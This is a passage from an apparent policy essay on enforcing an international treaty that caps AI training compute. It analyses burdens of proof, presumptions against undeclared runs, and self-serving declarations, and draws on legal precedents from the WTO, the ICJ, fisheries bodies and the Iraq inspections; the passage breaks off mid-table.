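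The declaration matters to the dispute mainly because it supplies the utilisation figure for this calculation. Without it, the accuser would have to guess the utilisation, and the state could answer that 30 per cent was just as likely, which would put the total at only 8.1 × 10²³. The declared 40 per cent was a forecast and cannot prove how well the chips performed, but the state chose the figure and can hardly call it an unreasonable starting point. The accuser has therefore made a prima facie case both that the declaration was wrong and that the run exceeded the cap.

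A smaller discrepancy would not shift the burden to the state. If the observers counted 21 days of chip use but might have miscounted by one, the state would have nothing to explain.

The accuser may have secrets of its own, such as an informant or the quality of its satellites. It would probably not have to reveal them in this case, because the technical body monitors declared sites and shares its data with the United States and China. Power readings from the site would show that the chips had worked past day 20.

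The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice. It does not have to respond to the allegation yet, and the draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline. A treaty could make this step more useful by requiring the state to confirm that it has ordered the developer to preserve its logs and checkpoints. If the developer deleted them afterwards, the treaty body would have good reason to suspect that they contained damaging evidence.

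The state must clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and shortened the deadline because AI can develop quickly. Five days is enough time to hand over the checkpoint from around day 20, repair logs and customer bills, but not to re-run much of the original work, since 16 chips could repeat less than two hours of it in that time.

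A statement that "the network failed" should not count as an answer by itself, since the state has records that would show when and for how long. If the state says nothing, a tribunal following the WTO approach would accept the accuser's prima facie case. The draft has no such rule and only allows the accuser to take the dispute to the Executive Council, so a state that expects to do badly may prefer to wait.

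Suppose the state answers with its repair logs for the four-day network fault and its bills for two days of customers' work. The accuser then has to respond to those records. It might point out that power use never fell during the supposed fault, although chips waiting for a broken network would normally draw less power. The state would then have to explain the power readings. The burden of production can pass back and forth several times, and each exchange should leave fewer days in dispute.

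At the next stage, the Executive Council provides any relevant information it has and may ask the technical body to collect documents or hold closed technical sessions. Inspectors could now re-run longer stretches of the training. The draft sets no deadline for the Council, although it sets strict time limits for the earlier stages. A state that has missed its five-day deadline could therefore gain weeks while the Council decides.

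The accuser may also ask for a challenge inspection if it has "credible information about dangerous AI activities". A mistake in a declaration might not meet that test, but a plausible case that the run passed the cap should. If the Council approves the inspection, the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, other countries may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A challenge inspection would add little at the declared data centre, where inspectors already have access, but would be much more useful if the accuser suspected that training had continued in another building.

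Refusing to admit inspectors would be far riskier for the state than giving a poor explanation. Carlson argues that blocking nuclear inspections is itself a serious breach of a country's safeguards agreement, and that the IAEA Board need not decide whether the country was also diverting material. Under an AI treaty, a refused inspection would likewise be much easier to prove than the compute total of a disputed run.

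The timetable also has to work while a run is in progress. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example run would pass the cap halfway through day 29. If the accuser complained at the end of day 21, the state's clarification would be due at the end of day 26. Even if the Council approved an inspection immediately, inspectors might not enter until the end of day 27. If the accuser took two more days to notice the overrun, inspectors could enter after the run had passed the cap.

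The draft lets the technical body pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, but not one that has continued past its declared dates. East Germany's nuclear safeguards agreement, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), required the country to take without delay any action that the Board called essential and urgent, even if the country had started a formal dispute about it. An AI treaty could similarly require a developer to save a checkpoint and stop when the declared dates end, and let the state argue for an extension afterwards.

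### When the evidence remains evenly balanced

Suppose the exchange has ended and nobody can tell whether the network fault was real. The repair logs look genuine, but the power readings do not match them. If inspectors accept the four days the state claims for the fault, five of the 11 days remain unexplained, which is too few for a breach at any usual utilisation. If they reject the claim, nine days remain unexplained, and training throughout those days at 40 per cent utilisation would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

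The state asserted the fault and could not prove it, so it loses on that point, and the four days should stay in the residual. But that failure does not prove that the state's chips were training rather than waiting. The accuser still has to persuade the treaty body that they were training, and that utilisation on those nine days averaged at least 38 per cent.

The burden of persuasion stays with the accuser unless the treaty moves it. An accuser could argue that the declaration has already moved it, because whoever asserts a fact has to prove it and the state asserted a total of 7.0 × 10²³. But the dispute is about the accuser's claim that the run broke the cap, and the state can defeat that claim by showing that the evidence is inadequate, without relying on its declared total.

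How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. Courts rarely put a number on the standard, but numbers make the effect easier to see:

| Certainty required | If the accuser must prove a breach, it wins when a breach is | If the state must prove compliance, it loses unless a breach is | Cases that turn on who has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50 per cent likely | Under 50 per cent likely | Exact ties |
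| 75 per cent | At least 75 per cent likely | At most 25 per cent likely | Between 25 and 75 per cent |
| 95 per cent | At least 95 per cent likely | At most 5 per cent likely | Between 5 and 95 per cent |

If the treaty body thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the run broke the cap, the state would win under the lowest standard of proof, regardless of which side had the burden. Under the highest standard, the side with the burden would lose.

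The choice between these standards is open. Carlson considers the balance of probabilities the usual standard in international fact-finding, but the ICJ required much greater certainty for a grave charge in *Corfu Channel*. An accusation of exceeding the cap would be a grave charge under a treaty meant to prevent human extinction. If the treaty body follows the ICJ, which party bears the burden of persuasion could decide most contested cases.

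It is reasonable to argue that the burden should move to the declaring state, because that state could have installed better meters and kept better logs, and its accuser could not. Missing one breach might also be far more dangerous than wrongly restricting one lawful run. But honest developers lose records too, and under a 95 per cent standard they would need nearly perfect ones. A harsh rule for declared runs could also discourage states from declaring them, unless the treaty treated undeclared runs at least as severely.

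A treaty could reduce the problem by using different rules for different consequences. It could require the state to show that its final declared total was more likely right than wrong, as the Third Circuit required of the steel company in *Allegheny Ludlum*. The accuser would still have to prove that the run broke the cap before anyone could impose sanctions or take away chips. In the meantime, doubt alone could justify extra meters or a pause, in the spirit of Article VII(3), because wrongly installing a meter does much less harm than wrongly finding that a government broke the treaty.

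### Secrecy as a reason not to answer

A checkpoint could reveal the developer's methods, and repair logs could show a rival how a data centre works, so the treaty body cannot treat every refusal to hand over such evidence as a sign of guilt.

*Corfu Channel* also involved a refusal of this kind, by the accuser. The ICJ asked Britain for the naval orders behind the ships' passage, and Britain withheld them on grounds of naval secrecy. The court said it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. The WTO has been firmer in principle. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Canada refused to give a panel details of how it had financed aircraft sales. The Appellate Body held that countries must answer such requests and that a panel may count a refusal against them, although it let stand the panel's decision not to do so in that case.

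Inspection treaties are usually designed to protect secrets while still letting inspectors get an answer. The model safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way.

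The same approach would suit training runs. A developer that will not hand over its day-20 checkpoint could load it onto an isolated computer, as in Shavit's method, and let inspectors confirm only how many tokens the model had processed. Inspectors can also check whether power use fell on day 20 without seeing the training data. If a state rejects every method of this kind and offers none of its own, it can no longer convincingly cite secrecy as an excuse.

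The example agreement makes the problem worse by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese company that gave the body sensitive records would in effect be giving them to the American government, and the reverse would be true of an American company. Another article denies countries access to models they did not train, but logs and monitoring data have no such protection. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, which would help only if the automated systems sent inspectors a limited result, such as a compute total, instead of the raw data.

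### A Council that can veto findings about its own members

If the run took place in a country outside the Executive Council, the United States and China could agree on a verdict and impose consequences, but either of them could veto a verdict about a run in its own country. The accused country could then also block a challenge inspection, which needs the Council's consensus, and reject the proposed inspectors, since the accuser and the accused must both approve the team. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, possibly including a decision to switch off its own chips.

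The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the opposite rule for challenge inspections. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An accused state therefore needs broad support to avoid inspection, whereas under the AI draft the United States or China would need only its own vote.

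The AI draft could not copy that rule unchanged because its council has only two members. Excluding the accused would leave its accuser to judge the case alone, and excluding both would leave nobody. A larger council would help, but Scher and colleagues want a small one that can adapt the treaty quickly, and they designed it around the two countries that any such treaty would need to work.

A more modest change would exempt factual findings from the veto. The technical body could report that five days remained unexplained and give the range of compute totals consistent with the evidence, while the Council kept control over sanctions. The accused could still avoid punishment but could not stop other members from learning that its explanation had failed.

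The accuser would have some leverage in any case. If China had left 11 days of one run unexplained, the American inspectors could withhold their written approval from its next declared run until China explained them. The burden of persuasion would then fall on the state that wants to train, because training cannot begin without agreement. But the Chinese inspectors could do the same to American companies, and one unresolved dispute could stop large training runs in both countries.

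The draft also allows any member to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, but a state may begin one without the Council's permission if it has "credible evidence" of a prohibited attempt to develop superintelligence. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the member that took it could veto any finding that it was unjustified. An accuser that could never win a ruling on the 31-day run might still decide for itself that the unexplained days were credible evidence.

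## Presumptions against undeclared runs

If the state had declared nothing about its 31-day run, the accuser would have had no forecast of 40 per cent utilisation. The accuser's estimates would range from 5.4 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the cap somewhere in between, and it would probably lose under the ordinary rules. Those rules alone would leave a state that hides a large run better off than one that declares it. To avoid this, the treaty could include a presumption. Once an accuser proved that an undeclared run took place, the treaty body would assume something unfavourable about the run unless the state showed otherwise.

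The accuser's main advantage is that it has much less to prove. It has to show only that the run passed the reporting tier of 10²² FLOP, and even its lowest estimate is 54 times that amount. Utilisation would have to be below 0.4 per cent for the run to fall under the tier, so uncertainty about utilisation no longer matters. An error of 20 per cent in the number of chips no longer matters either.

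The accuser still has to prove that the chips were training a model. The state might admit to training but claim that the chips did many small runs, each below the tier. That would require at least 55 runs of less than 14 hours each at 20 per cent utilisation, and more than 160 runs at 60 per cent. A laboratory testing many ideas might work like this, but it should be able to show the resulting models.

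A presumption against undeclared runs helps only if someone finds the run. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect anything below 100 to be quite hard to find. The cluster in the example has 1,024 chips, which is about the size at which detection becomes doubtful.

If the state releases the finished model, its test scores are further evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how much compute went into training the model, since larger runs generally produce better models. But an improved training method could make a small run look like a large one, and a government can avoid this check by keeping the model secret.

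### Four things a treaty could presume

"A presumption against undeclared runs" could mean any of four rules, and some are much harsher than others:

| What the treaty presumes | Meaning for the 31-day run | How the state could answer |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting breach | The state failed in its duty to declare the run | The run was below 10²² FLOP, or an exception covered it |
| A total above the cap | The run used more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Logs or a finished model that point to a lower total |
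| A prohibited aim | The developer was trying to build superintelligence | Evidence of an ordinary purpose |
| The accuser's estimate | The run used whatever total the accuser calculated | A better estimate |

A reporting breach hardly needs a presumption. If the accuser proves that the run passed the tier and the treaty body has no declaration on file, the breach is established. The treaty might still need a presumption that the government knew about the run, because that can be in doubt if a private company did the training.

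Presuming a total above the cap is a much bigger step, because many undeclared runs could not have come close to it. Sixteen H100s running for 31 days at 60 per cent utilisation would perform about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, a fortieth of the cap, so it would be absurd to presume a breach. A sensible rule would apply only where the evidence leaves a breach possible. For a run of the same length and utilisation, that means about 630 H100s or more.

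Adopting the accuser's estimate is a different rule, because the result depends on the utilisation the accuser chooses. The 31-day run comes to 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 35 per cent, which is within the cap, but 1.2 × 10²⁴ at 45 per cent, which exceeds it, so an accuser would naturally choose 45. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the percentage in advance, but that would create a second cap for undeclared runs, measured in chip-days. This cap would be about 29,000 H100-days at 40 per cent utilisation and about 19,500 at 60 per cent. The 31-day run took 31,744, so it would exceed both limits.

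### The assumption about aims in the example agreement

Under Article II(2)(a) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it.

An undeclared run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP meets the first condition but, on the most natural reading, not the second. The "limits" in Article IV are probably the caps on training and post-training, because Article XIII of the draft refers to "declared training or post-training within the limits of Article IV", which treats being declared and being within the limits as separate matters. One could argue that any run without approval violates Article IV, since that article also contains the duty to report, but then the second condition would add very little.

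On this reading of the clause, the treaty presumes the developer's aim only after the accuser proves that the 31-day run passed the cap. The clause could even apply to a declared run. If inspectors approved a run of 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP and the developer continued to 1.09 × 10²⁴, it is hard to say that the inspectors explicitly authorised the excess.

The assumption matters most under Article XII, which permits Protective Actions against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". Suppose a company trains a translation model without permission and ends slightly over the cap. Its government may have no interest in superintelligence, but under Article II(2)(a) the company's work counts as having that aim. A state that wanted to sabotage or bomb the data centre would not need evidence of what the company was trying to do, but it would still need credible evidence of the run, and its action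 would have to be necessary and proportionate.

The clause includes no right of rebuttal. It also appears among the draft's definitions, so it may work less like a presumption than like a rule that unauthorised training above the cap counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state could protest during the five days allowed for clarification, but the draft has no provision for evidence of an innocent purpose to change the outcome.

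A dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer wanted a translator, and Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. That is a reason to ignore the developer's real purpose, but the treaty already accounts for it by banning the run. The treaty could require the developer to stop and hand over the model without attributing an aim to anyone, and permit force only if there is actual evidence of the developer's aim.

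Elsewhere the draft uses "presumption" in an administrative sense. Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. These rules set the default decision on an application, which officials follow unless they have a special reason not to. They don't require anyone to accept a fact about the past.

### The European Union's presumption about large models

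The EU's AI Act already contains a presumption based on training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, if a general-purpose model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

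According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the classification stands, so the company bears the burden of persuasion. Technology's Legal Edge reports in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that Commission guidelines from July 2025 require the argument to concern what the model can do. As Erben and colleagues note, that may be difficult before training, when there is no model to test, but the company can compare its plans with existing models.

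A company cannot avoid the rules by failing to notify the Commission. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody reported, it may classify the model itself. It may also act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A company that objects can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

The EU rule is a useful precedent for a right of rebuttal, but it presumes something about a model from a known amount of compute, whereas a treaty rule against undeclared runs would presume an amount of compute from a missing declaration. A wrong presumption under the EU rule only means some testing and paperwork for a company, while one under the treaty would label a government as having broken an agreement meant to prevent human extinction.

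The EU rule would also not cover many of the runs that worry treaty drafters. The definition of a general-purpose model on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A government that secretly trained a model for its own laboratories could fall outside the rule.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such thresholds as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, not as an end in themselves. The treaty's reporting tier fits that description, but its cap doesn't, because it is a prohibition. Under that approach, an undeclared run above 10²² FLOP would be a good reason to investigate, and the presumption would determine the outcome if investigators got no answers.

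The Commission's AI Office has begun in roughly this way. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The office asked them how they were complying with the law, and it can evaluate the models itself if their answers are inadequate.

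### Missing answers in anti-dumping cases

Trade law has detailed rules for parties that refuse to answer. A company "dumps" goods when it exports them for less than their normal value, which is usually the price it charges at home. The importing country needs the exporter's records to calculate the difference, so its investigators send the company a questionnaire. Under Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, if the company withholds necessary information or seriously obstructs the investigation, the investigators may base their decision on the "facts available", which can include figures from the domestic companies that complained.

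For an AI treaty, this would mean accepting the accuser's estimate if the state refused to supply a better one. But the trade rules do not let investigators simply copy the complaint. Under Annex II of the agreement, they should treat second-hand information with "special circumspection" and check it against independent sources where they can. They also should not reject imperfect information from a company that has done its best. The annex does allow for a company that refuses to cooperate to get a worse result than one that cooperates.

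In *Mexico – Anti-Dumping Measures on Rice* (2005), Mexico had used "facts available" against American exporters it had never asked for information. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an exporter must first have a chance to supply the information. A treaty body would likewise have to ask about an undeclared run before presuming anything about its size.

The substitute facts also have to be plausible. In *China – GOES* (2012), a dispute over electrical steel, Chinese investigators lacked full information from two American steelmakers and assumed that all their sales had benefited from certain government purchasing programmes. A WTO panel rejected the assumption because the investigators had evidence against it. The same objection would apply to assuming that 1,024 chips ran at 100 per cent utilisation for 31 days, for a total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A total based on 40 per cent utilisation would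 be much easier to defend, and at 1.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP it would still be over the cap.

A mistaken anti-dumping decision leads to an import duty that is too high, which the importing country can later lower or refund. That makes the "facts available" rule a reasonable model for reversible measures, such as requiring a state to switch off the chips while it looks for its records. The rule is a weaker precedent for punishing the state as though someone had proved the breach.

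### Unregistered fishing vessels

Fishing organisations act on a missing registration alone. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas keeps a record of large vessels its members have authorised to fish for tuna. It treats any large vessel not on the record as unauthorised, and nobody has to prove that the owner deliberately avoided registration.

Under a rule the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization adopted in 1997, members presume that a vessel from a non-member country seen fishing in the organisation's area is undermining the conservation rules. If inspectors then find regulated species on board, the vessel may not land its catch in members' ports unless it can show, for example, that it caught the fish elsewhere. The captain knows where the fish came from, which port officials usually don't know.

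The fisheries presumption applies only after a vessel has been sighted, so members still have to find the vessel. It treats the fishing as unlawful but doesn't set the size of the catch. Fisheries law therefore gives stronger support for presuming a reporting breach than for presuming that training compute exceeded the cap. If inspectors found 1,024 H100s that were missing from the state's register of chips, they could immediately treat the cluster as unauthorised, but they would still have to work out how much training it had done.

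The fishing rule applies to countries that never agreed to it, and critics could object that a treaty cannot bind outsiders. Members can answer that they are only deciding who may use their own ports. Members of a compute treaty could use the same argument to justify refusing to sell chips to a non-member that trains models in secret. It would not justify attacking the non-member's data centre, although Article XII of the draft allows Protective Actions against non-members too.

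### What silence reveals

Economists have an argument for treating silence as an admission. Two versions of it appeared in 1981, in Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to the buyer. A seller with an excellent product will reveal its quality, because the buyer would otherwise assume it was average. The buyer then expects less of the sellers who stay silent, so those with fairly good products reveal their quality too. Eventually only the sellers with the worst products have no reason to reveal their quality, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller has one of them.

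Suppose five states have trained models using 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 × 10²³ FLOP. If none of them reveals its total, an observer who knows the five figures but not which state each belongs to will estimate every state's total at the average, 6.4 × 10²³. The three states with smaller runs can improve their reputations by proving their totals. The remaining two then average 10 × 10²³, so the state that used 8 × 10²³ also gains by proving its total. The observer now knows that the last state used 12 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the cap, although that state has revealed nothing.

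The argument depends on several conditions:

- The observer knows that each state has a run to disclose.
- States can prove their figures and cannot successfully lie about them.
- Disclosure costs very little.
- The observer actually draws the unfavourable conclusion from silence.

None of these can be relied on for training runs. A government may not know that a company in its territory has trained a model. If a state can file a false figure with little risk of detection, a developer that passed the cap can declare 8 × 10²³ FLOP and look like everyone else instead of staying silent.

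Under the draft, disclosure also has a drawback for developers, because it opens their code and data to foreign inspectors. A developer might even hide a run of 10²³ FLOP, which is within the cap, because the run used a forbidden technique.

The treaty makes declaration a legal duty, whereas the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models could choose whether to disclose. A state that stays silent breaks the law, which an honest government would normally want to avoid. Silence should therefore be stronger evidence against a state than it would be under a voluntary scheme, but how strong depends on how often honest states fail to declare.

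### How far silence changes the odds

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of runs within the cap go undeclared, through error or secrecy, and that 90 per cent of runs above the cap go undeclared, while the other 10 per cent are falsely declared. Runs above the cap are then 45 times as likely to be undeclared as runs within it, so learning that a run was undeclared multiplies the odds of a breach by 45.

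The result depends on how common breaches were in the first place. Out of 10,000 runs above the reporting tier:

| | If 1 run in 1,000 breaks the cap | If 1 run in 20 breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Over-cap runs | 10 | 500 |
| Over-cap runs that go undeclared | 9 | 450 |
| Other runs that go undeclared | About 200 | 190 |
| Chance that an undeclared run broke the cap | About 4 per cent | About 70 per cent |

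A presumption that undeclared runs are over the cap would be wrong about 24 times out of 25 if breaches are rare but usually right if they are fairly common, even though the evidence against the particular state is the same in both cases. With these figures, failure to declare a run is enough on its own to make a breach more likely than not only if more than about 2 per cent of all runs break the cap. For it to make a breach 95 per cent certain, about 30 per cent of all runs would have to break the cap.

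The size of the run should also matter. Most innocent failures to declare would probably involve runs just above the tier, where a developer could easily miscalculate. A developer planning a month of training on 1,024 chips would not expect to stay below 10²² FLOP. If only 1 in 1,000 runs of that scale within the cap went undeclared, a failure to declare would multiply the odds that a run had broken the cap by 900. Even if only 1 in 1,000 runs of that scale broke the cap, the chance that an undeclared one had done so would be about 47 per cent.

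Before applying the factor of 45, an accuser should ask how many developers with this many chips would choose to break the cap, possibly very few. The earlier estimate, from chips and days alone, gave the 31-day run a 58 per cent chance of having passed the cap, and multiplying those odds by 45 would give over 98 per cent. But that estimate ignores the developer's ability to decide when to stop. A developer that wanted to obey the cap would have watched its total and stopped in time, whatever its utilisation.

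The presumption that a posted letter arrived is easy to accept because most letters do arrive. A presumption that an undeclared run broke the cap may have to rest on fairness instead. The state could have prevented the uncertainty by declaring the run, while its accuser could do very little to obtain the missing information, so it is reasonable to make the state bear the risk. But the treaty body should then present its decision as a consequence of the state's failure to declare, not as a finding about how much compute the run used.

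### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

The history of weapons inspections in Iraq is the main argument against such presumptions. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles within 15 days, and then to give them up for destruction under international supervision. Iraq's declarations left out a great deal. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the hidden weapons without inspectors present or adequate records.

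Iraq later admitted to this destruction but could not prove how much it had destroyed. Until 1995 it had also denied ever having an offensive biological weapons programme, which gave others good reason to doubt its word. Inspectors compared what Iraq had made or imported with what they could confirm it had used or destroyed, and kept finding gaps. For example, Iraq declared that it produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it in 1991. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had offered no convincing evidence of the destruction.

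Speaking in February 2003 about 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for chemical agent, Blix warned that "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." The American and British governments, however, argued before invading in March that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, and presented its failure to account for the weapons as evidence that it still had them. Their case also relied on intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

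The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading countries set up to look for the weapons, found no stockpiles apart from munitions left over from before the Gulf War. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had lied about its programmes and obstructed inspectors for years, but much of what it claimed about the missing weapons was true.

A state could get into the same position with an undeclared training run. Suppose it finds out that one of its laboratories has trained a model in secret, panics, and deletes the model and the logs. The run may have used only 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but nobody can prove it now. If the treaty presumes that the run was over the cap and that its owner wanted superintelligence, other states may believe that a dangerous model survives on a hidden disk.

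Article V of the draft already deals with part of this problem. Broken or surplus AI chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction, and states may not destroy them without oversight. If Iraq had faced and obeyed such a rule, inspectors would have watched the weapons being destroyed. But a state that scrapped 1,024 chips on its own would be counted as still having them for years. The draft should provide a way to remove such chips from the count, such as inspecting the remains. A similar rule should forbid states from deleting the models and logs of undeclared runs.

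In their commentary on Protective Actions, Scher and colleagues cite Iraq as a precedent for enforcement. They mention the inspections and the bombing campaign of December 1998, which followed Iraq's failure to cooperate, but not the invasion of 2003. The invasion is at least as relevant, because the draft lets a single state act on "credible evidence" before the Executive Council has reviewed it. A treaty could reduce the danger of such action by stating that neither a presumption nor a missing record counts as credible evidence for this purpose.

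Supporters of a presumption can fairly say that the Iraq case concerned war, and that most of the consequences they want are much milder. Iraq's obligations also concerned weapons that inspectors could not find, whereas the accuser here must first prove that a particular run took place. But inspectors knew that Iraq had produced anthrax. They didn't know what had happened to it afterwards, and a presumption about that would have given the wrong answer.

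### Runs the government did not know about

States must declare private companies' runs as well as their own, but a government cannot declare a run it doesn't know about. Article IV(2)(g) partly allows for this. If a state discovers a training run above the thresholds, it must report the run to the technical body and halt it if it is still going. The developer may resume only with the body's approval.

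The treaty should not treat every government that makes such a report as a cheat. But "we didn't know" would be a convenient excuse, particularly if the company was working for the army. An accuser could try to prove that the government knew by using circumstantial evidence, as Britain did in *Corfu Channel*. That evidence might include the company's government contracts or its electricity supply.

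It can be unfair to blame one party for another's silence. In *US – Hot-Rolled Steel* (2001), American investigators wanted sales data from a California company half owned by the Japanese steelmaker Kawasaki. The company had joined the complaint against the Japanese producers and would not supply the data. The investigators held this against Kawasaki, but the WTO ruled that they had no good grounds for finding that Kawasaki had failed to cooperate. A government has far more power over companies in its territory than Kawasaki had over the California company, so it should have to show that it used that power.

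It could do this partly through its cloud companies. Erben and colleagues describe schemes that require these companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks must identify theirs. An American executive order of 2023 required something similar for foreign customers training highly capable models, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that President Trump revoked it on entering office. A state that ran such a scheme properly could produce its records to show that the company had lied to it, and would have a much stronger claim to ignorance than a state with no scheme.

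Even a good scheme could miss a developer that divides its work between several cloud companies. If those companies are in different countries, more than one government may have a duty to declare the run. The treaty would need to make one government responsible, probably the one with most of the chips in its territory. Otherwise, each could say it expected another to file the declaration.

### Honest mistakes about the reporting tier

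A developer may also believe that its run is too small to declare. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final run that produces the basic model, but the EU also counts later training and the generation of artificial training data. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10²¹ FLOP on the final run and 3 × 10²¹ on later training and artificial data. It would be below the tier if only the final run counted, but under the EU's method it would have an undeclared run of 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

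Plans can change too. A university group with 16 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation might plan to train for 15 days, continue for 20, and unintentionally pass the tier after about 18. The draft requires the group to report the run in advance, and by then it would be too late to do so.

These mistakes are plausible only near the tier. The 1,024 chips in the example would reach 10²² FLOP in about seven hours at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer that ran them for 31 days could not sensibly claim to have misunderstood the counting rules. A presumption that applied only to runs with a realistic chance of reaching the cap would therefore not affect most honest mistakes.

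### Rebuttal and late declarations

When the presumption applies, the state should have to prove only that the run stayed below the cap, not exactly how much compute it used. For the 31-day run, it could show that utilisation was below 36 per cent, or that the chips spent less than 19 days on training. It could also produce the finished model and enough records to show how much data the developer trained it on.

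A state's records of an undeclared run would be less convincing than those of a declared run. The state would not have filed a hash of them in advance, so it could have invented them after the accusation, or produced a smaller model and claimed that it was the run's result. Inspectors would have to rely more on outside evidence, such as the electricity company's records.

The draft's five-day deadline may be too short for a government that has just learned of a company's run. WTO members normally give exporters at least 30 days to answer an anti-dumping questionnaire. A reasonable compromise would be to stop the run and preserve the records immediately, then give the state a few weeks to answer.

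The consequences should become more serious only as the evidence gets stronger. If the run could not have reached the cap at any usual utilisation, the treaty body should record a reporting breach and perhaps require extra monitoring. If it could have, and the state fails to show that it didn't, the presumption could justify keeping the chips switched off and withholding approval for new runs. Sanctions and the seizure of hardware should still require proof that the run breached the cap, as they would for a declared run.

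States also need a reason to declare a run after missing the deadline. If a late declaration triggered the same presumption as continued silence, a government that discovered a secret run in one of its laboratories would do better to hide it and hope no one found out. The treaty could drop the presumption for any state that reports a run before anyone asks about it, provided the state halts the run and hands over the model and logs. A state that confessed only after receiving an accuser's notice would still have to overcome the presumption.

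The EU gives companies two weeks to notify the Commission, but a fixed number of days would not work well near a cap this low. In two weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, 1,024 H100s would perform 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the cap, while sixteen would perform less than 8 × 10²¹. It would be better to base the grace period on compute, so that a developer who passed the tier by mistake could declare the run without penalty until it reached 2 × 10²² FLOP. That would give the university group another 18 days and the owner of 1,024 chips about seven hours.

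## When a declaration fixes a self-serving baseline

Rules that penalise silence encourage states to declare their training runs, but a state that declares a run also gives the first account of it. The figure or counting method it declares becomes the baseline against which everyone judges later evidence. A state that wants to exceed the cap may therefore be better off declaring a carefully chosen baseline than declaring nothing.

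Suppose the developer with 1,024 H100s plans to train for 31 days and expects 40 per cent utilisation, which would bring the run to 1.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The state declares the correct chips and dates but gives the utilisation as 35 per cent, for a total of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Observers then see 1,024 chips busy for 31 days, as declared. When a state had declared only 20 days, its accuser could ask about the other 11, but this declaration leaves no extra days to ask about.

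A month of activity on that scale would have been suspicious in itself without a declaration, but now it looks like the lawful run that was declared. To show otherwise, an accuser has to disprove the 35 per cent figure, which is ordinary for language models and isn't contradicted by anything visible from outside. The state may also have chosen what to count, so an accuser who uses a different method seems to be changing the rules.

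### False, favourable and narrow figures

If the developer's trial runs showed 40 per cent and the state wrote 35, the declaration is false. Inspectors could prove this from the developer's logs if they could get genuine ones.

If the trial runs had instead given results between 34 and 41 per cent, the state could have defended any figure in that range, including the one it picked to keep the run under the cap. That estimate would have been favourable, but nobody could have called it a lie. Even if the run had reached 40 per cent, the declared total would still have been within the 30 per cent margin that the EU allows developers.

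A narrow figure is accurate but covers too little of the work. For example, the main training may have used exactly 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, as declared, while the developer used another 9 × 10²² FLOP on further training that the declaration doesn't mention. A narrow figure does the most harm when nobody outside the developer knows what it leaves out. DeepSeek's published chip-hours for its V3 model also left out some work, but the company said so.

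Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations from honest declarations of something the rules forbid, such as training data that includes banned biological sequences. A narrow figure is neither, because everything it includes is true but it omits the part that might be forbidden.

### What belongs to a run

Suppose a developer makes one model in the following steps:

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
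|---|---|---|
| Main training | 8.0 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²³ |
| Later training to improve its answers | 0.8 × 10²³ | 8.8 × 10²³ |
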